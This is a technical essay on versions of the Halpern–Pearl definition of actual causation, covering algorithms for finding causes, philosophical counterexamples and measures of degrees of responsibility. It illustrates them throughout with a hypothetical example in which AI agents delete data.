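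Halpern sees merit in each result. Calling the lightning a cause, as the earlier versions do, is natural. But those versions give the same answer whether the fire needed one source or two, while the 2015 version distinguishes the two cases. He suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense. He also proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier ones. The converse is false, because the man who loaded the unused gun is a cause under the 2001 version but not part of one under the 2015 version.

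The restriction to actual values also makes some verdicts depend less on hypothetical actions. In Wright's pollution case, only the larger firm's effluent was enough to cause the injury by itself. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, as under the NESS test, whether the smaller firm is a cause depends on what other amounts the larger firm could have discharged. Under the 2015 version, the smaller firm is not a cause whatever those amounts are, because the larger firm's actual discharge was enough without it. Halpern, discussing a similar case, concedes that in law one would typically want to treat the smaller polluter as a contributor, but he would handle this through degrees of blame instead.

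The choice of variables can still change the verdict. In the disjunctive fire, Halpern adds three variables that record whether the fire came from lightning alone, from the match alone, or from both. It came from both, so the first two are 0. If they are held at 0 and the lightning is removed, the fire does not start, so the lightning becomes a full cause under the 2015 version, as does the match by the same test. An analyst could instead add only the "match alone" variable, which is 1 if the match dropped and no lightning struck, and write that the fire occurs if there is lightning or if this variable is 1. The forest burns in exactly the same circumstances as before, but under all three versions the lightning is now the only cause, and the match is not even part of one.

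Halpern replies that someone who adds that single variable has shown an interest in whether the lightning was responsible. This reply is less reassuring when the modeller represents the arsonist and so has a stake in the answer.

### The three versions applied to the deletion example

In the deletion example, where D = A and (B or C), A's grant of access is a but-for cause, so every version of the definition counts it as an actual cause.

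Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, we can test B in the contingency C = 0. If B also sends nothing, D = min(1, max(0, 0)) = 0. If B sends its command, D = min(1, max(1, 0)) = 1, and D stays at 1 if C's command is restored. B is therefore a cause, with the witness W = {C}, w = 0, x′ = 0. The same reasoning applies to C, so all three agents are causes under these versions, as they are under the NESS test.

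The 2015 version requires C to stay at 1 when B is tested, so B = 1 is not a cause by itself, and neither is C = 1. Each is part of a cause made up of both. A = 1 and B = 1 do not form another joint cause, because A = 1 meets the other conditions without B = 1, and AC3 does not allow a cause to include unnecessary parts.

In the timed variant, B's command erased the data and C's did not, so EB was 1 and EC was 0. A still passes the but-for test. B is a cause under the 2015 version because, with EC held at 0, removing B's command gives EB = 0 and D = 0. B is also a cause under the earlier versions, with the contingency C = 0.

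C is not an actual cause under any version of the definition. Under the 2015 version, this follows directly because B's command erases the data whatever C does. The earlier versions require ruling out every contingency. C can affect the data only through EC. AC2(b) requires the loss to occur even with EC held at its actual value of 0, when only EB can produce it. Since C has no influence on EB, the data would be lost under that contingency even without C's command, so AC2(a) fails.

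| | Deletion example | Timed variant |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 version | A; B; C | A; B |
| 2005 version | A; B; C | A; B |
| 2015 version | A; B and C together | A; B |

In the original example, the 2015 column can be read as a list of repairs: block A, or block both B and C. A cause can be read this way only if its witness freezes no variables. In the timed variant, B alone is a cause, but if an engineer blocks only B, C's command erases the data a moment later.

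The modeller still influences the result. Let N be 1 if C sends its command and B does not, and write D = A and (B or N). The data are lost in the same cases as before, but N was actually 0, and freezing it there makes B a cause by itself and leaves C out. The mirror-image variable would make C a cause by itself and leave B out. An investigator would have to ask what fact about the incident such a variable records, a question that has a good answer for EB and EC in the timed variant.

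### How hard it is to check a cause

These tests each took a line or two of arithmetic because the models are tiny. In a large model, the number of possible contingencies can make the search much harder. In complexity theory, a problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given the right evidence. Under the 2015 version, a witness is such evidence, because a computer can check it by freezing the variables in W, changing X, and recomputing the outcome. Finding the witness may be far harder. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in NP. All known methods for solving such problems in general have running times that can grow exponentially.

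Under the earlier versions, checking a proposed witness can also require a hard search, because AC2(b) and AC2(bᵘ) must hold for every subset of certain variables. Problems with this nested form belong to the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP.

AC3 adds a different task: showing that no smaller part of the candidate would do. Under the 2015 version, a failure of AC3 can be verified quickly, given a smaller part that works. The classes D₁ᴾ and D₂ᴾ cover problems that combine the two tasks, with D₁ᴾ at the level of NP and D₂ᴾ at the level of Σ₂ᴾ.

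| | Is this single event a cause? | Is this set of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 version | Σ₂ᴾ-complete; NP-complete if every variable has two values | Does not arise, as causes are always single events |
| 2005 version | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even with two values | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 version | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz established the results for the 2001 version, and Aleksandrowicz and colleagues established those for the 2005 version. The 2005 correction, which dealt with the prisoner example, made checking harder, at least for two-valued models like the deletion example. Halpern's 2015 revision made it easier again, which helps explain why recent software uses that version.

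### What current algorithms can compute

An investigator usually wants the full list of causes, but until recently no program could produce it for any but small models. Solvers from around 2020 returned only one cause of minimum size and accepted only binary variables.

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, TrAC, that provably finds all the causes under the 2015 version of the definition, and only those. It works backwards from the outcome not happening to compute which combinations of variable values are compatible with that, then tests sets of earlier variables against those combinations. On the better rock-throwing model, it returns Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit as causes.

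In the worst case, the number of tests grows as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables that can influence the outcome, because each can be changed, frozen or left alone. The four-variable deletion example has a = 3 and at most 27 combinations, while a = 14 gives almost 4.8 million. In practice, shortcuts remove most of these tests, and memory becomes the limit before running time does. TrAC finished all 390 random two-valued models with 3 to 15 variables on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, but failed at 16. Each further variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so doubling the memory allows roughly one more variable.

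Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, search larger models for causes by using the models' structure. Their algorithm, ISI, first finds which changes to the outcome's direct inputs would prevent the outcome. It then replaces each changed variable with that variable's own inputs and repeats the search one step further back. The exact version of ISI provably finds all the causes, but faster approximate versions may miss some.

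Their main test is a model of several attackers trying to steal a computer's master key, with 11 variables for each attacker and three shared ones. ISI found the full set of causes for 2, 5 and 10 attackers in 0.02, 0.15 and 1.23 seconds on average. With 10 attackers, the model has 113 variables. The key-theft model suits ISI, so this result does not make ISI seven or eight times as powerful as TrAC. Each variable has few inputs apart from the links between attackers, and Reyd and colleagues acknowledge that this design limits the combinations ISI must consider. On small random models where every cause was a single event, a simpler search needed less computation.

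ISI also requires a map of which variables feed into which, and an investigator may get that map wrong. Reyd and colleagues tested this on 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables, altering the map but not the equations. When they added one or two false inputs per variable, ISI still found exactly the right causes in every model, with about twice the computation. When they removed up to one true input per variable, it found exactly the right causes in only 40 per cent of the models, and when they removed up to two, in 14 per cent. If it is unclear from a log whether one agent read another's message, including the link is therefore safer than omitting it.

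Randomness causes further errors, which matters for AI agents that may act differently when run again. Reyd and colleagues gave each variable a 10 per cent chance of taking a wrong value and estimated each intervention's effect from repeated runs. A simpler search than ISI then found exactly the right causes in about 70 per cent of the models. The method requires a threshold for how rare the outcome must become before an intervention counts as preventing it. With a badly chosen threshold, the figure fell to 37 per cent.

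All these programs need an existing model or a simulator that can compute what would have happened under different conditions. Reyd and colleagues know of no real system for which anyone has written a structural causal model and established the actual causes. The programs' speeds and success rates therefore come from tests on invented systems, whose equations are correct by definition.

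## Which cases break the definitions of actual causation?

A program that finds every cause under a definition is only as accurate as the definition. Philosophers test definitions with short stories in which the right answer seems obvious. In some of these stories, the versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition give answers that most people reject. Several of the stories involve more than one agent, so a wrong answer means crediting or blaming the wrong agent.

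### Credit for preventing nothing

In the case known as bogus prevention, an assassin has poison ready for a man's coffee but decides at the last minute not to use it. The man's bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the man drinks it and survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause his survival, since there was no poison for it to act on.

Let H = 1 if the assassin holds back, T = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and S = 1 if the man survives. Then S = H ∨ T, and in the actual case all three are 1. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, one may test T with H set to 0, so that the assassin uses the poison. The man then survives only if the antidote is in the coffee, so the antidote is a cause. The 2015 version keeps H at 1, and the man survives whatever the bodyguard does. The antidote is therefore not a cause by itself, but it is part of one, because changing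 H and T together would kill the man. Halpern finds this fairly reasonable, though he grants that intuitions may differ.

The same thing happens if agent C is set to block B's delete commands, but B sends none. Under the earlier versions of the definition, C's blocking rule caused the data to survive.

The case is hard because S = H or T has the same form as the equation for a forest fire that either lightning or a match could start. The match seems to be a cause of the fire, but the antidote doesn't seem to be a cause of the survival. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, conclude that no definition based only on the equations can get both cases right.

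### Votes against that count as causes

In Jonathan Livengood's example, one candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under every version, the two losing voters did not cause the victory. But if there is also a third candidate, who gets no votes, the 2001 and 2005 versions count the two losing voters as causes. In the contingency where eight of the winner's supporters switch to the third candidate, the count is 9–2–8 and the winner still wins. If one of the losing voters also switches to the third candidate, the count is 9–1–9, a tie. Under that contingency, the victory depends on the losing voter staying with the loser.

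The 2015 version avoids this because the winner's supporters did not in fact switch. Its causes are the groups of supporters just large enough to change the result by switching. Each of the 24,310 such groups has eight members, since eight switches turn 17–2 into 9–10 (Halpern's paper gives the number as ten). Every supporter belongs to some of these groups, but no losing voter does.

The fault could easily arise in a panel of AI reviewers. Suppose four agents vote on a deletion, which goes ahead only if "approve" gets more votes than any other option. Three approve and one rejects. If "approve" and "reject" are the only options, the agent that voted to reject is not a cause of the deletion. If there is a third option, "escalate to a human", the earlier versions make that agent a cause even though nobody chose to escalate. This is because if one approver had escalated, "approve" would still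 have won with two votes, but if the rejecting agent had escalated too, the vote would have been tied at two each and the deletion would have stopped.

Clark Glymour and colleagues devised a vote that is a problem for all three versions. Five people on a ranch choose between staying by the campfire and going on a round-up. If the first two voters agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first voter, the first voter's choice wins. In every other case, the majority decides. In the example, the first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire.

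| | Votes | Rule that applies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | First two agree | 1 |
| First vote changed | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | Majority | 0 |
| Second vote changed | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | First voter against four | 1 |
| Second and third changed | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Majority | 0 |

The first vote passes the but-for test, so it is a cause under every version. The 2001 and 2005 versions also count the other four votes as causes, including the three for the campfire. This is because, in the last two rows, the second voter has chosen the campfire, and the round-up wins if the third voter also chooses the campfire but loses if the third voter chooses the round-up.

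Under the 2015 version, only the first vote is a cause by itself. The second vote is part of a cause, but only together with one of the three votes on the other side. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes caused the round-up, but no version gives that answer in this model.

### The obedient gang

In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour object mainly to the 2015 version of his definition. In their example, a gang leader orders his men to join him in a murder. They obey, everyone shoots at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. With a single follower, let L = 1 if the leader shoots, F = 1 if the follower shoots, and K = 1 if the victim dies. The equations are F = L and K = L or F.

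If the leader doesn't fire (L = 0), the follower doesn't either (F = 0) and the victim lives, so the leader is a but-for cause. If only F is set to 0, the leader's bullet still kills the victim. Changing both would save him, but AC3 rules out the pair as a cause because changing L alone is enough. Under this definition, the follower is therefore neither a cause of the death nor part of one, even though he shot the victim. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result".

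The result is the same if the follower might have disobeyed. Halpern handles uncertain behaviour by assigning probabilities to several deterministic models and applying his definition in each. In the models where the follower obeys, his shot is not a cause, for the reason just given. In the others, he does not shoot, and the leader's bullet kills the victim anyway. The probability that the follower is a cause is therefore zero, however likely he is to obey.

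The 2001 and 2005 versions do count the follower as a cause, because in the contingency where the leader does not shoot, the death depends on the follower's shot. He also passes the NESS test, since his shot was sufficient. So the restriction to actual values, which helped with the antidote and the losing voters, is what excludes the follower as a cause.

Rosenberg and Glymour think the 2015 verdict is right for a machine. If one faulty part drives another, the first part is the one to replace. Halpern told them that he accepts the verdict for this structure. They object to using the same verdict to decide who is responsible for a death.

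An AI agent that directs obedient subagents can have this structure. Suppose a planner P sends a delete command itself and has subagents B and C send it too whenever it does. Then B = P, C = P and D = A and (P or B or C). Under the 2015 version, the causes are A's grant of access and P's action, and the subagents' actions are not causes. If the planner only gives the order and sends no command, then D = A and (B or C), and B and C together are a cause again. B and C do the same thing in both cases, but they count as a cause only when the planner doesn't also send the command.

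### Adding variables for the mechanism

Halpern usually handles such cases by adding variables that describe how the outcome came about. For the ranch vote, he adds one variable for each rule, recording whether the rule applied and which choice it favoured. The rule about a lone first voter did not apply. If we hold that fixed and change the second vote, the majority decides and the campfire wins. The second vote now counts as a cause by itself, as Halpern thinks it should.

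A similar repair works for Rosenberg and Glymour's version of the gang example. Their model uses one variable for both the leader's order and his shot. If the order gets its own variable, O, then L = O, F = O and K = L or F, and the order is a but-for cause. Changing either shot alone leaves the victim dead, but changing both saves him, so the two shots together are a cause and the follower's shot is part of it. An investigator could do the same for a planner whose log records its instructions separately from its own commands. The repair isn't possible if the leader's shot is itself the signal, or if the subagents copy whatever the planner does.

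If adding variables can change the verdict, the worry is that people can add variables to get whatever verdict they want. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on and the train arrives. If the model has one variable for which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If it has separate variables for "the train went left" and "the train went right", flipping the switch is a cause under all three versions of the definition. This is because we can hold fixed the fact that the train did not go left while supposing that the engineer had not flipped the switch. The train is then on neither track and never arrives.

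In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective. A traffic engineer may blame an accident on the design of the road, and a sociologist may blame the pub beside it, and each can be right in a suitable model. But once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, and experiments can in principle check them. Halpern therefore wants the parties to argue about the model. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes must defend the model that supports this claim, and the other side must know what counts as a fair objection to it.

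They suggest several grounds for challenging a model, including instability. If a verdict keeps reversing as a modeller adds detail, nobody should rely on the version that happens to favour one side. If the verdict settles down, that is a reason to accept it. They suspected that new variables change a verdict only when those variables create a new route from cause to effect, but had no general proof.

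Different variables must also not be logically related. No model should include both "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly", because nobody can set the first to false and the second to true. This rule excludes the "match alone" variable in the forest fire, unless it stands for some separate physical process, because nobody can hold it at 0 while the match drops and no lightning strikes. It also excludes the variable for "C sends its command and B does not", which made B the only cause of the two in the deletion example. The rule allows EB and EC, which record whose command erased the data, because a command can arrive and fail to erase anything.

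The rule does not exclude the two railway variables, because a train could derail before it reached the left-hand track. Halpern answers that a world in which the switch points left but the train does not go left is less normal than what happened.

### Ranking worlds by normality

*Graded Causation and Defaults* turns this answer into a general method. The modeller ranks worlds, which are assignments of values to the model's variables, by how normal they are. "Normal" can mean statistically common, or required by a law, a promise or the proper working of a machine. A world used to show that something is a cause must be at least as normal as the actual one.

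This distinguishes the antidote from the match. Showing that the antidote was a cause requires a world in which the assassin poisons the coffee, and that world is not at least as normal as the actual one, whereas the match requires only a world with no match and no lightning, which is more normal. The method also grades causes by the most normal world that supports each one, which helps explain why people usually name one cause when several qualify.

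A ranking can change verdicts as easily as a new variable can. Suppose flowers die in hot weather while their owner is away, and a neighbour does not water them. The deaths depend on both the heat and the neighbour's inaction. Philosophers hold at least four views about the neighbour, and a suitable ranking produces each:

- If doing nothing is always more normal than acting, the neighbour is not a cause.
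- If watering is as normal as not watering, but cool weather is more normal still, the neighbour is a lesser cause than the heat.
- If watering is about as normal as cool weather, the neighbour is as much a cause as the heat, and so is everyone else on the street.
- If the ranking depends on obligations, the neighbour is a cause only if, for instance, she had promised to water the flowers.

Halpern and Hitchcock see this flexibility as an advantage of the method, because it shows how people can agree on the equations and still disagree about the cause. They answer the complaint that it makes causation subjective by saying that the equations remain objective and that actual causation is "the wrong place to look for objectivity". People's causal judgements do shift with norms in experiments, and a lawyer who relies on a norm has to argue for it. If an AI monitoring agent could have blocked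 the deletion and did nothing, the lawyer could point to its operator's written policy, which may settle whether blocking was the agent's job.

Rosenberg and Glymour object that adding normality to the 2015 version makes it give wrong verdicts in cases it had handled correctly. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because of a possible world in which Billy, who is accurate, throws but does not hit. That world is abnormal, so once normality is added, her throw is no longer a cause by itself. Halpern replies that the world "does not seem so abnormal", but they think he is reasoning backwards from the verdict he needs. They count four successive proposals about normality in his book. The last favours possibilities that need few interventions, so each variable held at its actual value counts against a possibility, even though holding variables at their actual values was the central idea of the 2015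 version.

The basic normality rule cannot help with the gang either. It only removes possibilities that would show something to be a cause, and under the 2015 version no possibility shows the follower to be a cause.

### Rival definitions

Some researchers have replaced the definition instead of repairing it. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) sets aside intuitions about examples and starts from the purpose of causal claims, which he takes to be helping people learn and communicate how a system works. Since any model may be wrong in detail, he also considers simpler models, made by cutting links between variables and leaving open whatever those links determined. A cut must remove every route between the two variables, and the remaining model must still guarantee what actually happened. One event is a cause of another if, in some such model, the second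 might not have occurred without the first.

Once the link from EC to D is cut in the timed variant of the deletion example, the data are lost if B's command erases them and may or may not be lost otherwise. B is a cause because the data might have survived without B's command. C is not a cause because it no longer has any path to the loss. In the original example, cutting C's link makes B a cause by itself and cutting B's link makes C a cause by itself, whereas under the 2015 version only the pair counts as a cause.

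The new definition also corrects one that Beckers published in 2021. Suppose Suzy does not throw and Billy breaks the bottle. If the model includes a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate, her not throwing counts as a cause of the breakage under the 2021 definition but not under the 2025 one.

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) still hold facts fixed but no longer require structural equations. They count one event as a cause of another if there is some true statement such that, had it stayed true and the first event not occurred, the second would not have occurred. In their example, Bob runs away from a bomb that a 100-digit code would disarm, and it explodes. Under the 2015 version, his running away is a cause because he could have prevented the explosion by entering the right code instead. Under one form of the new definition, the answer depends on what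 Bob would actually have entered had he stayed, so running away was not a cause if he did not know the code. This seems a better way to treat an agent that could have stopped a deletion only by guessing a password.

Their approach also allows backtracking, which means supposing that earlier events had been different too. If neither child throws in the most similar world where Billy doesn't throw, the bottle survives there and Billy's throw becomes a cause. Likewise, if B and C are copies acting on the same maintenance ticket, C's late command could count as a cause of a loss it did nothing to produce. Holding the background circumstances fixed prevents this. The user must also limit which true statements can be held fixed, because without a limit on "or" statements, everything that happened becomes a cause.

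J. Dmitri Gallow addresses the instability of models with a theory in which removing an inessential variable never changes the verdict. He treats a cause as something that passes on a departure from default behaviour. On that view, the antidote did not cause the man's survival, because surviving was the default. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther start from a model that leaves open whether the cause and the effect occurred, add the cause, and check whether the effect follows, instead of asking what would have happened without the cause. Given A's grant of access, B's command is enough for the loss to follow, so B is a cause without having to be paired with C.

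Pluralists deny that there is one relation for these definitions to capture. Ned Hall distinguishes *dependence*, where the effect would not have happened without the cause, from *production*, where the cause brings about the effect through a connected process. In the timed variant, B's command produced the loss, although the loss did not depend on it. If a monitoring agent stayed silent when it could have blocked both commands, the loss depended on its silence, but the silence did not produce the loss. An investigator can report both dependence and production without deciding which is the real meaning of "cause".

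## How can responsibility come in degrees?

Under the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, A, B and C are all causes of the data loss. This classification does not distinguish A, on which the loss depended, from B and C, which duplicated each other. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) uses the contingencies already in the definition to assign each action a numerical degree of responsibility. The more changes needed to make the outcome depend on an action, the lower its degree of responsibility.

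### Counting the changes

An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 0 if the action is not a cause and 1/(k+1) if it is, where k is the smallest number of variables that must be changed from their actual values to make the outcome depend on the action. The contingency must still satisfy AC2, and variables held at their actual values do not count toward k.

In an 11–0 election, six votes are enough to win, so the result depends on one supporter's vote only if exactly five others support the same candidate. Ten others did, so five must switch, which makes k = 5 and her degree of responsibility 1/6. At 6–5, nobody else has to switch, so each of the six has degree 1, and the five who voted for the loser have degree 0. At 1001–0, a majority is 501, so 500 others must switch and each voter's degree is 1/501.

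The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose n agents act and any m of them would have been enough. One agent's action is decisive if exactly m − 1 of the others act. Since n − 1 others acted, n − m of them would have to refrain for the agent's action to be decisive, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(n − m + 1). If twenty people push a bus over a cliff and fourteen would have been enough, each has degree 1/7.

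In the deletion example, the loss depends on A as things stand, so A has degree 1. B and C were both senders, but one would have been enough, so each has degree 1/2.

The measure had an early use in checking computer programs. If a program must satisfy a condition at least once and does so in three states, each state has degree of responsibility 1/3, and the program would still meet the requirement if the condition failed in any two of them. Chockler and Halpern therefore suggest using the measure to test fault tolerance, since nothing else makes up for the failure of a component with degree 1.

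In the Suzy and Billy case, the degree of responsibility depends on the model. In the naive model, the bottle depends on Suzy's throw only if Billy holds back, so k = 1 and her degree is 1/2. In the better model, the bottle depends on her throw when BH is held at its actual value of 0. This requires no changes, so k = 0 and her degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern let a modeller rule out that contingency as unreasonable, which returns her degree to 1/2. Similarly, B's degree in the timed variant is 1, or 1/2 if the modeller rules out a case in which C's command arrives first and erases nothing, and C's degree is 0 either way.

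### The measure under the 2015 definition

The 2015 version needs a different formula because it fixes other variables only at their actual values and often counts several actions as a cause only together. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of variables in a cause that includes the action, |W| is the number of variables held fixed to show that X is a cause, and X and W are chosen to make the total as small as possible.

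The degrees of responsibility in the deletion example stay the same. A is a cause by itself with nothing frozen, so its degree is 1/1. B and C form a joint cause of size two, so each has a degree of 1/2. In the 11–0 election, the smallest joint causes are groups of six supporters, so each voter still has a degree of 1/6.

B's degree does change in the timed variant. B is a cause by itself, but only with EC frozen at 0, so the total is 2 and B's degree is 1/2 instead of 1. Suzy gets 1/2 in the better model for the same reason. If a second late command arrived after C's and had its own variable, the analyst would have to freeze that too, and B's degree would fall to 1/3. But B's command would still have erased all the data by itself, and it is hard to see why commands that did nothing should reduce B's responsibility.

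The two versions also give different results for the follower who fires because his gang leader does. His degree of responsibility is 1/2 under the original measure, since only the leader's shot has to change, and 0 under the adapted one, since he is not part of any cause.

Alechina and colleagues wanted to apply the measure to team plans, such as a road upgrade in which one contractor lays cables and another surfaces the road. The equations for such plans contain no "not", so it is quick to check whether something is a cause. Finding the degree of responsibility is still NP-complete, except when each task depends on a single fixed set of earlier tasks, which makes it quick too.

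### Where the numbers mislead

The degrees in the deletion example sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. In the 6–5 election they sum to 6, and in the 11–0 election to 11/6. Multiplying the $90,000 loss by each agent's degree would therefore collect $180,000. Dividing every degree by the total first would give A $45,000 and B and C $22,500 each. But the same division turns the 6–5 voter's degree from 1 into 1/6, which mainly reflects how many people were on her side.

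A more serious problem is dilution. Suppose B's operator runs a second copy of B, and it sends a delete command too. Three agents have now sent a command when one was enough, so B, its copy and C each have degree 1/3. B and C have dropped from 1/2 to 1/3 although neither behaved any better. With ten senders, each would have 1/10. A company that suspended any agent with a degree of 1/2 or more would have suspended both B and C without the copy, but neither with it.

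Responsibility for failing to act dilutes in the same way. If a plan needs two tasks and only one agent neglects its task, that agent has degree 1 for the plan's failure. If both neglect their tasks, each has degree 1/2, so one agent's neglect lowers the other's responsibility.

Dilution is appropriate when measuring fault tolerance, because each spare component makes the others less critical. It becomes a problem when someone treats the number as a measure of how far an agent should answer for what it did.

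Adding a variable to the model can remove some of the dilution. If B and its copy both act on one instruction from their operator, the investigator can include that instruction as a variable. Changing it is then enough to make the loss depend on C, so C's degree returns to 1/2. The instruction's degree is also 1/2, and the two copies stay at 1/3. This helps only if the investigator knows that the copies had a common instruction, and it doesn't reduce the dilution among ten agents that act independently.

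The measure also uses only the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on an action, and not how many ways there are to make those changes. A voter in the 11–0 election has degree 1/6, and there are 252 ways to choose the five others who must switch. If six people each do something that would have caused the harm alone, each also has degree 1/6, but the only way to make any one of them decisive is to remove the other five.

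This measure can hide a difference between agents in the same incident. Suppose a senior agent can delete a file alone, while two junior agents can delete it only together, and all three send the command. The deletion would depend on the senior agent if either junior held back, and on each junior if the senior held back. Each case takes only one change, so all three agents have degree 1/2, even though only the senior agent could have deleted the file alone.

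Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions several alternatives. The degree could fall faster, as 1/2ᵏ, but that would make dilution worse, since B and C would go from 1/2 to 1/4 when the copy joined. One could also weight the variables. In Halpern's example, two voters who control 8 and 3 votes both support the winner, and each may split their votes. The smaller voter has degree 1/2, because the larger could split 4–4, and would still have 1/2 with one vote to the larger voter's 1,000. Weights would lower that degree, but somebody has to choose them. They can also mislead, because if a third voter casts 10 votes for the other side, the first two both seem fully responsible for the 11–10 win, despite their difference in size.

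Halpern's last suggestion is to count how many changes make an action decisive. The larger voter can change an 8–0 vote in eight ways, and three of them (3–5, 4–4 and 5–3) make the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 3/8. Halpern had not worked out what this would imply in general.

### Counting sufficient sets instead

*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) scores each agent by counting the sufficient sets of the NESS test in which the agent's action is necessary, then dividing that count by the total for all agents. The result generalises the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power.

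In the deletion example, A is necessary in all three sufficient sets, while B and C are necessary in one each, so their degrees of responsibility are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

The measure also distinguishes the senior agent from the two juniors. The senior is necessary in three sufficient sets, one consisting of the senior alone and two consisting of the senior and one junior. Each junior is necessary only in the set consisting of the two juniors. The degrees are again 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure gave each agent 1/2.

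Dilution still occurs when the copy of B is added. There are then seven sufficient sets, each made up of A and at least one sender. A is necessary in all seven, while each sender is necessary only in the set that contains just that sender and A.

| | A | B | C | Copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern, three agents | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Chockler and Halpern, with the copy | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
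| Braham and van Hees, three agents | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | – |
| Braham and van Hees, with the copy | 7/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

Braham and van Hees's measure handles additional senders worse than Chockler and Halpern's. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the senders' degrees add up to 1 whether there are two senders or three. Under Braham and van Hees's, adding the third sender lowers the senders' combined share from 2/5 to 3/10 and raises A's share by the same amount. With ten senders, A would be necessary in 1,023 sets and each sender in one, so A would bear 99 per cent of the responsibility even though A granted access only once.

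The choice of model matters here, as it does for the NESS test. In the timed variant, a model without EB and EC gives C the same degree of responsibility as B, 1/5, even though C's command did nothing.

These degrees sum to one only because of the division at the end. The count is not based on how a loss should be split, whereas the Shapley value starts from the problem of dividing a total.

### Is there anything to measure?

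The two measures give different results for a case with three agents and one equation. This might mean that one of them is wrong, or that what both are meant to measure does not exist.

Lawyers have a practical reason to hope that causation comes in degrees, because the law would then need only to choose the point on the scale at which liability begins. The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that it does. He thinks a cause's influence weakens along a chain of events, though a cause that starts out strong enough can still outweigh a later one. Sara Bernstein writes that moral philosophers need an account of causal contribution to explain what causation adds to responsibility, but she doubts that metaphysics can supply the kind of difference they need.

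Alex Kaiserman takes a middle position. He says that nothing is more of a cause than anything else, but one of several joint causes can contribute more than another. Similarly, if Alice and Bob surround a tree together, neither surrounds it more than the other, but one may contribute more to surrounding it.

Carolina Sartorio argued in *More of a Cause?* (2019) that all such degrees are an illusion. Demirtas (2022) describes Sartorio's two main cases in *Causation comes in degrees* and then replies to them. In the first, you shoot at a victim, and a bird slows your bullet and dislodges a boulder. Neither the slowed bullet nor the boulder could kill the victim alone, but together they do, so your shot is necessary for the death but not sufficient. In the second, you are one of many people who shoot at the same moment. Your shot is sufficient but not necessary, because any one of the bullets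 would have been enough.

You were more of a cause in the first case if degrees measure how close an action comes to being necessary, and in the second if they measure how close it comes to being sufficient. Sartorio finds both criteria plausible and sees no principled way to choose between them. Chockler and Halpern's measure uses necessity, so your degree is 1 in the case with the bird and 1/10 if you are one of ten shooters.

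The conflict can also arise within a single incident. Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* compares the beans in a stew, which make up most of the dish but could be replaced by another kind, with the cilantro, which is a small but irreplaceable part. The same conflict appears in the deletion example if A grants 99 per cent of access requests, B and C each send a delete command on 1 per cent of days, and all three act independently. The chance of losing the data is then 99 per cent on a day when B sends its command, but only about 2 per cent on a day when A grants access. B came far closer than A to being sufficient for the loss, but only A was necessary for it.

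Sartorio is interested in the case of war. Some theorists hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. If she is right, civilians' immunity needs a different basis.

Demirtas answers that disagreement between criteria proves little. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, but few people conclude that rightness is an illusion. Theories of causation disagree about whether duplicate causes are causes at all, and nobody gives up on causation because of that. This is a fair reply to an objection based only on the conflict between criteria, but it leaves open which criterion an investigator should use for A and B.

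Demirtas bases his positive case on how widely people compare causes, in medicine and history as much as in court. In one example, an orchard needs 1,000 apples picked. Suzy picks 600 and Billy picks 400, and it seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more. Demirtas suggests that the degree to which something causes an outcome might be the portion of the outcome that depends on it, an idea he also finds in Victor Tadros's work.

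Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, have a good answer to examples of this kind. Suppose X and Z each pour ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake, but nearly all of Z's evaporates first. X is more to blame for the pollution. One could explain this by saying that X was more of a cause, but one could equally say that X caused more pollution. On the second explanation, the pollution comes in degrees, and causation can stay a matter of yes or no. Similarly, Suzy caused more of the pile of apples.

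This works for anything divisible into parts. If B had erased 600 records and C the other 400, an investigator could simply report those numbers. It does not work for a death, or for a loss that any one command would have caused in full, and Demirtas concedes that his own idea of portions also has trouble with such cases. Baron and colleagues would instead use some other graded feature, such as closeness to necessity, under its own name. They say that no single measure could serve every purpose for which people want degrees of causation.

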